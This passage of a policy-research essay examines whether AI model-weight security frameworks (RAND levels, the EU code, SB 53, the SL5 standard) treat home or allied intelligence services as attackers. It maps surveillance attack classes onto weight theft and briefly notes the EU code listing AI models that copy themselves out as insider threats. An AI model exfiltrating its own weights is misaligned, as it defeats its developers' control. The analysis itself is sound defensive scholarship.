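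A government that obtained a copy of a model would have none of a developer's duties under the New York law. Those duties apply to a "person", which the law defines as including individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". The developer has to explain how it protects the weights, but an agency that acquires them does not, even if its security is worse. New York could not easily regulate the NSA in any case, but the gap matters to a developer that agrees to share a model, because only a contract would then require the agency to protect it.

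### The EU asks developers to name their attackers

Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must specify whom their security is meant to stop, in a statement called a "Security Goal". Neither state law clearly requires this. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and it must take account of how capable the developer's models are now and are likely to become.

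The code defines non-state external threats almost exactly as RAND defines an OC3 operation, with about ten experienced professionals working for several months. The main differences are that the code gives the budget in euros (up to €1 million) and excludes state attackers.

Ten officers from France's DGSE could therefore count as OC3, but the EU code doesn't class them as a "non-state external threat", even if they use the same methods as ten criminals. The difference has little effect for an operation this small, since defenses that stop the criminals should stop most of what the officers try. It matters much more for larger operations. The code gives no headcount or budget for a state attacker, so developers have no official figure to plan for beyond the ten-person group.

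The code's minimum requirements cover states more clearly where they deal with insiders. They define an insider threat as a "hostile operation" by someone with access to sensitive resources. The examples include senior managers, members of the research team and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, as well as AI models that copy themselves out. The definition makes no exception for insiders who work for a state. An engineer recruited by the Chinese ministry would clearly count, and so would one recruited by the CIA, unless the company argued that helping its own government was not "hostile". That argument looks weak, because the code's examples involve people acting against their own organization, whatever their reasons.

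Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in version 2.2 of its policy, which excluded state-compromised insiders and everyone with standing access to the weights. A signatory could not simply copy that exclusion into its Security Goal, but it could adopt weaker measures against insiders than against hackers if it showed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Other state attacks count only if they come from "expected threat actors". A signatory could meet the requirement in several ways. Here are three invented Security Goals, each of which also covers insiders:

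- "We protect against non-state external threats, and we do not expect any others."
- "We also protect against the intelligence services of countries hostile to the European Union."
- "We also protect against any operation up to RAND's OC4."

A frontier developer would struggle to justify expecting no state attackers, given how many companies and governments warn about them. The goal about hostile countries would be easier to defend, and it would exclude the NSA, GCHQ and DGSE. The goal based on OC4 would include all three without naming them. Naming them could be awkward because signatories send their Security Goals to the European Commission's AI Office. If Mistral named DGSE as an attacker, it would be telling an EU body that it distrusted a member state's intelligence service.

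The code encourages this kind of answer but does not require it. Developers must explain how far their defenses align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights, but they do not have to reach SL3, SL4 or any other RAND level.

Britain also leaves part of the threat assessment to organizations. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* sets baseline principles for AI systems and the organizations that develop and use them. One principle, according to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, is to evaluate the threats to the system and manage the risks. An AI company in London following this principle has to consider whether GCHQ is a threat to it, and the answer depends partly on how the company judges GCHQ's intentions.

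### Harm that includes surveillance

The harms a framework covers also affect which states a developer should expect as attackers. Anthropic left determined states out of ASL-3 because it thought the models concerned would not help those states much with weapons. That reasoning would not be enough under the EU code, which requires developers to consider a wider set of risks, including those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its more specific examples include privacy, democratic processes and "concentration of power".

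If an American agency stole a model and used it to sort through millions of people's private messages, the theft could threaten privacy and other fundamental rights even if the model added nothing to the government's ability to make weapons. A signatory therefore has a reason, absent from Anthropic's old standard, to consider friendly services. The reason is strongest for a home or allied government with access to a lot of personal data, which could quickly put the model to use. But the developer still decides whether the risk is large enough to count for its own models, and it might conclude that a government's surveillance would change little.

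The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. For models that aren't exempt, signatories must provide certain defenses or equivalents, including encrypting the weights, limiting who can reach them, checking the backgrounds of people with access, and testing staff integrity. Most of these defenses work against any thief. Signatories must also keep a register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored. On a plain reading, this would include a copy on a classified government machine, which an agency might want to keep off any company's records.

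Secrecy laws create a similar problem for the reports that signatories send to the AI Office. A developer must normally provide its report without redactions, and must update it if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. But it can remove information when "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it. An American court could order a developer to hand over its weights and keep the order secret, and the developer might then have to omit the order from its report. France might be able to do the same to Mistral.

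This exception helps a government only if its law binds the developer, so the developer's home state can use it most. China could not easily use it to hide access to an American developer's model, because a Chinese secrecy order would normally have no force over the company. SB 53 allows similar redactions in the documents developers publish, to protect American national security or comply with federal law. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as the need for secrecy allows, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

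## Have other security standards counted friendly states as attackers?

Several security standards have counted friendly states as attackers. In 2014, the engineers who write the internet's technical standards agreed to treat mass surveillance as an attack, whoever carries it out. A year later, a threat model for the internet named the NSA and GCHQ. Microsoft compared government snooping to sophisticated hacking, and France certifies cloud services partly on how well they are protected from the laws of non-European countries, including allies. Most of these defenses address secret interception or foreign legal orders, and none gives a company much protection against a lawful order from its own government.

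### An attack whatever the motive

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets the rules that computers follow to exchange email, web pages and other data. Its members discussed surveillance at a meeting in November 2013, five months after the first stories based on Edward Snowden's leaks, and then on mailing lists. Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) recorded the group's consensus in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258).

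Pervasive monitoring is widespread and often secret surveillance, which can cover the content of messages as well as details such as who contacted whom. Farrell and Tschofenig used "attack" in a technical sense, to mean "behavior that subverts the intent of communicating parties without the agreement of those parties". This differs from the ordinary sense of an aggressive act by an opponent, and few British people would say that GCHQ was attacking them. Under the technical definition, secretly recording two people's emails is an attack because they did not agree to it, whether the person recording is a criminal, an advertiser or an intelligence officer looking for terrorists.

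They had a practical reason for ignoring motive. A wiretap works the same way whoever installs it, so engineers cannot design a system that stops the worst eavesdroppers and lets others through, "no matter how benevolent some might consider them to be". This reasoning largely applies to covert theft of model weights. If a spy logs in with an engineer's stolen password, the system cannot distinguish a CIA spy from one working for China's Ministry of State Security. The argument is weaker for legal orders, because an order identifies its issuer and a company can treat it differently from a hack.

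Under this wording, people who write internet standards need a good answer if someone asks whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to their design, but they do not have to add a section about it. A developer could likewise prepare a good answer about whether friendly intelligence services are relevant to its own security plan, without publicly accusing any of them.

Farrell and Tschofenig hoped better standards would make surveillance more expensive and harder to keep secret, but they did not claim that standards would end it. The IETF cannot make companies adopt its standards, and it left legal and political questions to others. The definition also needed an exception for useful monitoring, such as spam filtering, that might fit it without being part of an attack.

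Raising the attacker's costs would do less to prevent weight theft than to prevent mass surveillance. Mass surveillance depends on each conversation being cheap to collect, so even a small extra cost per conversation adds up. Someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once, against one company, and a state willing to spend up to $1 billion on an OC5 operation could absorb costs that would make mass surveillance impractical.

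### When a company helps the attacker

Barnes, Schneier and colleagues (2015) turned the principle into a threat model in *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (RFC 7624). They started with an imaginary attacker who can watch all traffic on a network but never alters it. They noted that before 2013, people outside network security would have thought even this assumption close to paranoid. They then added abilities that Snowden's documents attributed to the NSA and GCHQ. They saw little reason to think that only American and British agencies did such things, and pointed out that China's internet filtering system used some similar techniques.

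The resulting threat model has six classes of attack. Barnes and colleagues wrote about communications, so the right-hand column is an attempt to apply their classes to weights.

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Possible equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Copies data as it travels | Copies weights on their way between data centers |
| Passive inference | Draws conclusions from encrypted or partial data | Works out when and where a developer moves a large file |
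| Active | Changes or inserts data as it travels | Tampers with a software update for the machines that hold the weights |
| Static key exfiltration | Gets a long-lasting key, once or rarely | Gets the key to a stored weight file |
| Dynamic key exfiltration | Gets a new key for each session | Weakens a random number generator and predicts the key for each transfer |
| Content exfiltration | Gets stored data from someone who has it | Gets the unencrypted weights from the developer or its cloud provider |

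The last three classes depend on a "collaborator", someone with legitimate access who passes keys or data to the attacker. The collaborator may be willing, or may be a company that doesn't know the attacker has taken over its systems. Barnes and colleagues also write that a national government "may be able to compel participation within its borders", but will find it much harder to recruit collaborators abroad. Like RAND, they did not quantify this home advantage.

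They also argued that legal limits on surveillance in one country cannot remove the risk to the internet as a whole, because agencies in other countries can carry out the same surveillance. For example, an American developer who trusts American courts to restrain the NSA would still have to plan for Britain's GCHQ.

Their comparison between handing over content and handing over keys is useful for protecting weights. The content of a communication is usually far larger than the key that encrypts it, so handing over content creates more traffic for someone to notice. A 1-terabyte weight file might have a key of only 32 bytes, so RAND's slow cables would hold back the file but not the key. An attacker who had already copied an encrypted backup would need only the key, so a developer has to protect its encrypted copies too.

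The IETF's definition of an attack is harder to apply to a developer that hands over its own weights. When an email company gives users' messages to an agency without their consent, the handover counts as an attack on the users even if a court ordered it. But a developer owns its weights, so if it complies, the agency may not have overridden anyone else's wishes. The definition fits better when a cloud company hosts a developer's weights and secretly copies them for an agency. The developer is then in the same position as the email user, and the cloud company is the collaborator.

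### What Google and Microsoft changed

On October 30, 2013, the Washington Post published leaked documents suggesting that the NSA had tapped the links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's, according to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013). The program, Muscular, relied on a large British cable-tapping program, according to *Who Is the Opponent?*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Email encrypted on its way to Google could then travel unencrypted between the company's data centers.

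The NSA already had a lawful way to get data from Google, which had been part of another program, Prism, since 2009. Through Prism, the NSA obtained foreigners' email using a channel that the FBI used for court-approved wiretaps. Muscular is therefore good evidence that a home government can have reason to steal data even when it can order a company to hand it over. Anderson writes that Muscular reminded the industry that "the agencies will also hack you if they can", even if a company complies with warrants.

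But the NSA wanted customers' messages, not Google's technology. It also tapped the links overseas, where most American legal restrictions didn't apply, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NSA intercepts links to Google Yahoo data centers*. An American developer that sent weights to a data center abroad might expose them in the same way. Keeping every copy in the United States would give the developer more legal protection from the NSA, but would also expose it more to American court orders.

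Google had begun to encrypt these links before the Washington Post's October story. It approved the project in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, when Prism became public, according to Benton Institute's *Google encrypts data amid backlash against NSA spying*. By March 2014, Google was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between its data centers. In *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability*, Lidzborski (2014) called this a top priority after the revelations of summer 2013. Gmail also began to use an encrypted connection every time someone checked or sent email.

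Encryption makes a tapped cable much less useful unless the NSA also has the keys, but it doesn't protect against Prism, which gets data from the company itself. Google publicly called for "urgent reform" in response to Muscular, but a company cannot change surveillance law on its own.

In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith (2013), wrote that government snooping "potentially now constitutes an 'advanced persistent threat'", a term security specialists use for skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. He blamed "some governments" without naming the United States, and said Microsoft had no direct evidence that any government had broken into its customers' data. The company nevertheless announced legal and engineering changes, including a plan to encrypt customers' content moving between data centers by the end of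 2014. It also promised to encrypt stored content, but gave no date.

A developer could use most of the same engineering to protect weights, but Perfect Forward Secrecy, which Microsoft adopted, would only partly help. It gives each session temporary keys and then discards them, so someone who later steals a long-term key cannot read old recorded traffic. This works when a developer moves weights between buildings, but not for a stored weight file, because the developer must keep the key to open the file and run the model again.

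On the legal side, Smith promised to tell business and government customers about orders for their data, and to challenge gag orders in court. Microsoft would also object on jurisdictional grounds when a government demanded customers' content stored in another country. A developer could likewise fight a gag order, or object on jurisdictional grounds if, for example, an American court demanded a copy of its weights held in France. The promise to notify customers is harder to apply because the weights belong to the developer, which would have to decide in advance whom to tell, such as its board or a regulator.

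Microsoft did not promise to refuse lawful orders. Smith wanted governments to "use legal process rather than technological brute force", so a government that switched from tapping cables to serving warrants would be doing what he asked. Legal process brings in a judge and gives the company a chance to object, but for a developer that wants to keep its weights from its own government, it may only change how the government gets them.

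Microsoft also planned to open centers where government customers could inspect its source code for back doors. These inspections could reassure a foreign government that the NSA had not tampered with a product. An intelligence service might also use them to look for flaws to exploit, much as the intelligence service of a developer's home country could learn from testing the developer's defenses.

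### What security textbooks teach

Two textbooks for security engineers count friendly governments as possible attackers. Anderson discusses four groups of state opponents and puts "the USA and its allies" ahead of China, Russia and the Arab world.

Some of his cases are closer to an AI developer's situation than RAND's examples of operations by friendly services, because they involve American and British agencies breaking into companies in friendly countries. In 2010 and 2011, GCHQ hacked Belgacom, Belgium's main telephone company. The agency identified three important technical employees, took over their computers when they visited sites such as LinkedIn, and installed malicious software on dozens of servers. The NSA and GCHQ also hacked Gemalto, a Franco-Dutch maker of SIM cards. The agencies identified its system administrators, tricked them with fraudulent messages, and sought the keys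 that protect mobile phone traffic.

These cases are a good reason for Mistral to include American and British services in its threat model. Both agencies were willing to break into a European company that had something useful to them. However, they wanted to listen to phone calls, not copy a competitor's product. They might want to steal a model for similar reasons if it could translate or sort what they intercepted.

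Google's textbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes governments more generally. In its chapter on attackers, *Understanding Adversaries*, Adkins, Huska and Barnason list "Governments and Law Enforcement" alongside criminals, activists and insiders. One heading is "Policing domestic activity", so they include governments that break into systems at home. Their example is NSO Group, which sold phone surveillance software to governments. The stated targets were terrorists and criminals, but some customers also used it against journalists and activists. They say the ethics of such surveillance is hotly debated, especially in countries without strong laws and oversight.

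Adkins and colleagues recommend studying how attackers work before worrying about who they are, because attackers can disguise themselves. They also warn against assuming that a powerful attacker will use an expensive method, since some major intelligence operations have relied on simple password theft. So an American developer that saw an ordinary phishing email would have little basis for ruling out either the NSA or a Chinese service. They also describe an NSA operation in which officers intercepted shipments of Cisco equipment and added back doors, though they call such cases very rare.

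The book's advice on insiders, like Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, applies whichever state has recruited an employee. But some of the book's assumptions favor the home state. In one example, a company sells microprocessors to its government's military, and "other governments" may want to steal the designs. Weights are similarly valuable technology, so a reader who followed the example closely could leave the home government off a list of possible attackers. The passage on customers' data is broader, warning that any intelligence or law enforcement agency might want private messages. The chapter also expresses the hope that an attack will become expensive and risky enough for someone to expose it to other victims and "government authorities", but telling those authorities would help less if they had ordered the attack.

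Anderson offers a reason to leave some states out of a threat model. A complex system cannot resist every possible threat and still do useful work at a reasonable cost, so engineers have to judge the abilities and motives of likely opponents. A developer could reasonably spend its money on defending against Chinese attacks first, but it would still need to assess the NSA and GCHQ before deciding that they were less urgent.

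### Rules against an ally's laws

France treats foreign legal orders as a security problem in SecNumCloud, the requirements that its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets for trusted cloud services. According to the version history in *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), the March 2022 edition mainly added protection against non-European law. ANSSI says in a leaflet that this protection includes technical separation of computer systems and restrictions on how the service operates.

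"Non-European law" is defined by identity, regardless of hostility, so it covers American law as well as Chinese law. American law is a main concern in the European debate. The EU's foreign policy research institute, EUISS (2025), attributes this concern to the Patriot Act, the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if they store it abroad.

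Suppose Mistral keeps its weights in a Paris data center owned by an American cloud company. An American court might be able to order that company to copy them, perhaps without telling Mistral. If Mistral moved the weights to a French company that met the SecNumCloud requirements, it should be much harder to obtain them through an American court order. This protection carries over well to weights because it depends on who controls the computers, not on the kind of file stored.

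SecNumCloud certification would not necessarily stop the NSA from hacking Mistral. In its leaflet, ANSSI promises that a certified service is robust against the most common cyberattacks, which is a much lower standard than resisting an OC5 operation. To resist one, Mistral would need something like RAND's SL5. Certification would also give Mistral no extra protection from French courts or from the intelligence agencies DGSE and DGSI. In a filing on SecNumCloud, the software industry group BSA quoted a passage of French law that gives the country's intelligence services a mission to collect information in France and abroad.

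Similar terms caused a long dispute over the EU's proposed certification scheme for cloud services. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, released a first draft in December 2020. According to *Oceans Apart* (Propp, 2023), a leaked draft from May 2023 would have reserved the highest certification level for providers based in the EU and immune from foreign law. EUISS reports that France supported such terms, along with Italy, Spain, Germany and many European cloud companies. Opponents said the terms would exclude too many companies, especially American ones, and bring politics into a technical scheme.

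Supporters explicitly treated the laws of allies and rivals as the same risk. A letter in Global Security Mag's *EUCS ensuring full transparency and protection for European cloud users* gave the "Chinese National Intelligence Law or US CLOUD Act" as examples. It called access under such laws "unlawful" because the access could break European privacy law even if an American court had approved it. This makes clear whose law decides, which California's phrase "unauthorized transfer" does not.

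A later draft dropped the requirements on ownership and immunity from foreign law. France then tried to keep the right to use SecNumCloud at home and helped delay a vote on the draft, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cyber certification scheme postponed once again*. The dispute was still holding up the scheme in April 2025 (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025, *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*). In November 2025, Germany reportedly argued that foreign influence was a national security matter for member states and that EU law did not allow certification schemes to cover it (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2025). This argument was about who should make such rules and does not imply that American legal access is harmless.

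The dispute is weak evidence that governments refuse to treat allies as threats, because American cloud companies could also have lost customers. The scheme was formally voluntary, but other EU rules could let authorities require certified providers, according to ITIF's *The EU’s Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025). The IETF's definition did not exclude any company from a market, so it was probably easier to agree on. Few countries have followed France on their own. Cullen International's *Only a few national cloud schemes include sovereignty and data residency requirements* (2026) surveyed 19 EU countries and found few schemes with such requirements, which include limits on non-EU shareholders.

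An American developer could adopt the French approach by storing its weights only with companies that foreign courts cannot give orders to. That would help if a British court tried to get the weights through a cloud provider in London. It would not protect the weights from American courts, and it could make a US government order easier to enforce because every copy would be under American control.

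## Is the silence an exclusion, and what explains it?

Most AI security frameworks do not exclude friendly intelligence services in their definitions of an attacker. They tend to stop treating these services as attackers later, in the examples, the choice of helpers and the detailed rules, and this happens with a developer's home services much more than with allied ones. Some policy proposals treat only rivals as attackers. None of the authors explains the omission, so every explanation is partly a guess, although some have much better evidence than others.

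### Five questions for each document

Two more documents help show the range. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advise the White House on models with dangerous hacking skills. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose four safeguards for companies whose AI systems do much of their research. This second team works in several countries, with some members at Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China.

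The table gives the answers to five questions, from the point of view of an American developer:

- Does the definition depend on who the attacker is?
- Does the document call state attackers "foreign" or "adversaries"?
- Does it leave out lawful orders, for example by covering only "unauthorized" access?
- Are rivals the only states it names as attackers?
- Does it give home agencies a part in protecting the developer?

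Each "yes" makes it easier for a planner to leave out the home government.

| Document | Identity? | "Foreign" or "adversary"? | Lawful orders left out? | Only rivals named? | Home agencies protect? | Home services as attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | No | Both, in places | Mostly | No | Yes | Included, but the estimates fit them poorly |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | No | "Adversaries" | Not mentioned | None named | Yes, if available | Silent |
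| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | No | No | Not mentioned | None named | Possible regulator | Silent |
| Google's framework, version 3.1 | No | Not in its definition of misuse | Not mentioned | None named there | Possible adviser | Silent |
| Clymer and colleagues | No | No | Not mentioned | None named | Yes | Silent |
| California's SB 53 | No | Not in its clause on weights | Probably | None named there | May receive incident reports | Silent on theft |
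| EU code of practice | Only to separate states from other attackers | Not in its Security Goal | Not mentioned | None named there | No role for American agencies | Left to the developer |
| Commerce Department's list | Yes | Both | Does not apply | Yes | Advise on the list | Excluded outright |
| Rosen and Covino | Mostly | "Adversaries" | Probably | Yes | Yes | Excluded by implication |

Only the Commerce Department's list explicitly excludes the home government. SB 53 makes an explicit exception for lawful federal activity, and RAND states a caveat about home soil, but neither clearly changes who counts as a thief of model weights.

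Rosen and Covino exclude friendly services by implication, though they never say that the NSA or GCHQ would not steal a model. They warn of "highly capable state and criminal actors", a phrase that would include the NSA if it stood alone. But they want to protect American models from "adversarial theft and sabotage", and the only rival they name is China, whose AI industry they place seven to eight months behind. They say the NSA should help developers detect threats, and they treat Britain's AI Security Institute as a partner for joint tests.

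The other documents are mostly silent. One way to tell silence from an implied exclusion is to imagine a developer in another country using the same text. DeepSeek could follow Clymer and colleagues as written. Its "home government" would be China's, and the NSA would be one of the outside actors who might steal its software. Rosen and Covino's text would not transfer in the same way, because following it would mean inviting the NSA to look for intruders in DeepSeek's data centers.

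Nobody appears to have published a direct discussion of this omission in frontier AI security. RAND's caveat about home soil comes closest.

### The case that nothing is missing

If a framework's standard is to resist any operation with 1,000 experts and $1 billion, it already covers the NSA and anyone else with those resources, so it does not need to name them.

RAND's interview questions support this reading. RAND asked experts which defenses become relevant only against more capable attackers, and gave "APTs, insider threats, state actors" as examples. (APTs are advanced persistent threats, the term Microsoft used for government snooping.) RAND did not limit the question to foreign states, so an expert who knew of a method available only to a home government could have mentioned it.

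The word "adversary" is also weaker evidence of exclusion than it looks. In computer security, it can mean anyone who attacks a system, not just a hostile country as in ordinary political speech. Nevo and colleagues use "adversarial operational capacity" for all five of their categories, the lowest of which is a hobbyist with $1,000. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for buildings that run trained models at SL5, aims to stop "the most-advanced nation-state adversaries". That phrase refers to how advanced a state is, and by that measure the United States would rank near the top.

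These documents are also silent about rival governments. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* names neither China nor Russia as an attacker. If leaving the NSA unnamed meant excluding it, the standard would also exclude China's Ministry of State Security.

RAND also leaves others to decide which attackers to defend against. It calls its framework for algorithmic insights "conditional rather than prescriptive" because the framework describes what a developer would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular level of attacker. RAND's earlier report on weights similarly says that its security levels do not by themselves determine how secure a company has to be. A company therefore has to decide for itself whether the NSA might mount an OC5 operation, and if it thinks so, it can look up SL5.

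### How friendly services drop out in practice

This defense works well for the definitions but less well for the pages that follow them. RAND's appendix gives ten examples of attacks through people, such as bribery, extortion and placing spies in jobs. Nine involve Cuba, Russia, the Soviet Union or China. They include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. The tenth, the FBI's wiretap tool Carnivore, involved a court rather than a recruited employee.

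The appendix openly describes American hacking and code-breaking, so an engineer who read it would learn to suspect the NSA of weakening an encryption product. But it includes almost nothing to suggest that an American agency might recruit one of the engineer's colleagues, even though a home service has some of its biggest advantages in recruiting insiders.

RAND also assumes a foreign attacker in some of its arguments. To show that ordinary precautions are inadequate, it cites a US government assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure. It rightly concludes that the resources available to those industries do not reliably protect them from "foreign nations", though the conclusion would be equally sound without the word "foreign".

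Some of the nationality checks in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* come from NIST SP 800-53, a large catalog of security measures that NIST wrote mainly for federal agencies. The standard reproduces controls from the catalog and adds its own guidance under each one. NIST's text on screening suppliers' staff mentions "citizenship, and nationality", and its text on reviewing suppliers mentions foreign ownership. These checks suit a federal agency, which does not plan to keep out its own government, but the SL5 standard repeats them even though it does not specify its attacker's nationality.

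Clymer and colleagues define attackers broadly and treat the home government as a trusted helper in the same short list of safeguards. They ask developers to stop "internal and external actors" from stealing critical AI software, a phrase that covers every government. They also ask developers to tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks from new capabilities, including those of models used only inside the company. The home government would then be among the first to hear about the most valuable models. Clymer and colleagues want both safeguards in place before AI systems can reach catastrophic capabilities rapidly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people.

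Both readings are therefore right, but about different parts of the documents. RAND's definition of OC5 includes the NSA, but employees learn whom to distrust mainly from the examples, training and reporting rules, and those mostly concern foreign governments. The gap between the definition and what employees learn is smaller for allied services such as GCHQ, because rules about foreign contacts and foreign owners cover them.

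### Explanations with some evidence

An explanation needs evidence that a circumstance exists and that it affected what the authors wrote. Several explanations have evidence of the circumstance, but few have evidence of its effect.

Borrowing from NIST's catalog is the best-supported explanation, though only a partial one. The SL5 Task Force says it built on the catalog because high-security organizations have tested it thoroughly, many already use it, and the format shows clearly what SL5 adds. None of these reasons concerns trust in the US government. The nationality checks came with the borrowed text, so nobody had to decide that American agencies were harmless. Borrowing does not explain the rule on reporting foreign contacts, which the task force wrote into its own guidance.

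Scope explains some of the silence about lawful orders. RAND limited its report to theft and copying, and to what AI organizations can do for themselves, leaving government action to other work. That was a reasonable way to keep a long report manageable, but later authors who borrowed the levels also adopted these limits.

Developers also need a state's help against stronger rivals. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief, bases its case for help on China's record of hacking. The security company CrowdStrike found that activity linked to China rose by 150 percent in 2024. Recent targets included Microsoft, the State Department and telephone companies. The telephone breach was so serious that American officials advised people to switch to encrypted messages. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a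 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that most developers are at Security Level 2 or 3 and that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research and development. It concludes that government involvement is probably necessary, both for expertise and because companies lack the incentive to spend enough themselves.

This is good evidence that a developer would want the NSA's help. It is also a sensible reason to write about China first, since a security team with limited money should begin with the attackers it knows are active. It is a weaker reason to leave the NSA out altogether, because a developer can rely on the agency and still limit its access, just as a bank relies on its guards but doesn't let one guard hold every key. CrowdStrike's figures also cover only activity that someone detected and linked to China, so they don't measure how often friendly services do the same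 thing.

The frameworks' authors and advisers also come from overlapping professional groups. RAND thanks Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Anne Neuberger, who once ran the agency's cybersecurity directorate. It also thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. The SL5 standard also acknowledges these three men. The SL5 Task Force's technical group includes government security specialists, and its executive group includes national security leaders. RAND also interviewed government experts for its study of how other industries enforce security rules.

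People with this background may naturally think of the FBI as the place to report a crime and of China as the likely criminal, though the effect on the documents is hard to show and some evidence counts against it. RAND consulted former NSA leaders and still published a long list of American operations. Former officials know what their agencies can do better than almost anyone, so a group without them would probably have written a weaker account of every state. RAND also notes that not all the experts it consulted supported its conclusions.

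Finally, a company's private threat model may cover more than its published one. RAND writes that organizations develop their own threat models, "and rightfully so", because they have information that they cannot responsibly share. So Anthropic or OpenAI could have an internal document that names the NSA, with no outward sign of it.

RAND's remark shows that private threat models exist, but not what they contain. RAND also sees a problem with relying on them alone. One security team's unusual view could affect people far beyond the company, so policymakers need some way to understand how its measures translate into security. If a company has planned for attacks by its own government, not saying so does little harm to its defenses, but a customer or regulator cannot tell it apart from a company that never considered the threat.

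### Explanations that are mostly inference

One likely reason for the silence about legal orders is that a company cannot lawfully resist a valid one. It can go to court, as Microsoft promised to do in 2013, but it has to obey if it loses. Listing the courts as attackers would look strange, and a plan to defeat a valid order could be illegal. The legal point is strong, but none of these papers gives it as a reason for the wording. It also doesn't apply to secret break-ins without legal authority, which are crimes that a company may lawfully defend itself against, whichever agency is responsible.

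The authors may also think a home government should have access. Clymer and colleagues come closest to saying so. They worry about "adaptation lag", in which AI capabilities improve so fast that laws and safety measures fall behind. When they wrote, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before release, so a government could miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Clymer and colleagues want continuous testing of internally used models, and suggest interviews with technical staff and perhaps new legal powers to intervene quickly. In 2026, Rosen and Covino found that the existing American agreements still seemed to cover only models intended for the public.

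A government that tests a dangerous model with the company's knowledge is doing something useful, and it would be wrong to call it an attacker. But permission to test a model doesn't include permission to copy its weights. Clymer and colleagues ask for information and oversight, not the weight file, so their argument supports leaving inspectors out of a threat model, but not thieves from another part of the same government. Other authors may have had the same idea, but this is a guess.

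Naming its own government could also harm a company. If it publicly listed the NSA as a threat, it might upset a customer, a regulator and a source of advice. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in February 2026 shows that the American government can punish a company that displeases it, but that quarrel came too late to explain the silence in RAND's 2024 report or the EU's 2025 code. Microsoft's reference in 2013 to "some governments" suggests that companies were already careful, but Microsoft did not give its reason.

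Fear of embarrassment explains only why companies don't name the NSA. They can avoid that embarrassment by writing "any state", which includes the NSA without accusing it. It doesn't explain why they would ask staff about foreign contacts rather than contacts with "any intelligence service", which would be just as polite.

### Is the home government a threat or a protector?

Some writers want the government much closer to the companies. In a 2025 War on the Rocks essay, the author argues that AI labs still operate like commercial technology companies when they should be "treated like strategic national assets". The essay responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for more disclosure and oversight. The author agrees with the proposal but doubts that transparency can handle threats from AI systems that may exceed human intelligence. The author has also written extensively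 about the harms of excessive state secrecy, and so does not trust government by reflex.

Rosen and Covino propose a program based on the same general view. The NSA would offer threat detection to developers and to the data centers that hold their model weights. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American spy agencies, would collect information on AI risks and warn companies. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, would evaluate internal models, with at least $84 million a year from Congress. The Energy Department would negotiate access to frontier models for research in secure government facilities.

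This program would give developers things they cannot produce themselves, such as intelligence on what China's hackers are planning, which a company cannot legally spy to obtain. Several of the most sensitive parts are also voluntary. Companies could decline the NSA's offer, and CAISI would have to negotiate its tests. But a service that looks for intruders usually needs to see much of a network's activity. Rosen and Covino treat that access as a gain for security, which it is if the government uses it only to protect the network.

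The American government also has a formal process, which RAND mentions, for deciding whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it secret and exploit it. Under this Vulnerability Equities Process, an agency could warn a developer about Chinese hackers while keeping quiet about a flaw in the developer's own software. China goes further, according to RAND, and requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the product's maker.

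Work on securing weights gives less space to the view that a home government is itself a threat. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says only that government involvement "carries its own risks". Clymer and colleagues mention reduced concentration of power as a possible benefit of letting AI capabilities spread. But they favor caution once models can rapidly become capable of causing extreme catastrophes, until society has shown that it can withstand attacks on that scale.

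Anthropic has taken the danger seriously in another way, through its contracts. The terms it defended against the Pentagon make sense only if the company thinks its own government might use a model in ways Anthropic should prevent. But a contract binds a government only when it buys access, so it wouldn't stop an agency that has its own copy of the model.

The argument for treating the home government as a threat depends on what that government can do with a model. A foreign service that stole one could spy on Americans from a distance, but an American agency already has police powers and large amounts of data inside the country. Supporters of closer government involvement can reply that courts, elections and Congress restrain American agencies, and that nothing comparable restrains China's. They can add that a developer that refuses the NSA's help may lose its weights to China.

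Much therefore depends on whether the usual restraints would still work if an agency held a powerful model in secret, since judges and legislators can't restrain the use of a model they don't know about. A company is not an obvious substitute for them, because it is unelected and has its own commercial interests.

A developer can take the NSA's advice without settling that dispute. It could accept warnings about Chinese hackers and still refuse to give the agency an account on the machines that hold the weights. RAND's SL4 rule against third-party access, read literally, already requires this refusal. Rosen and Covino do not say whether their partnership would need an exception.

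## What goes unplanned when friendly states are left out?

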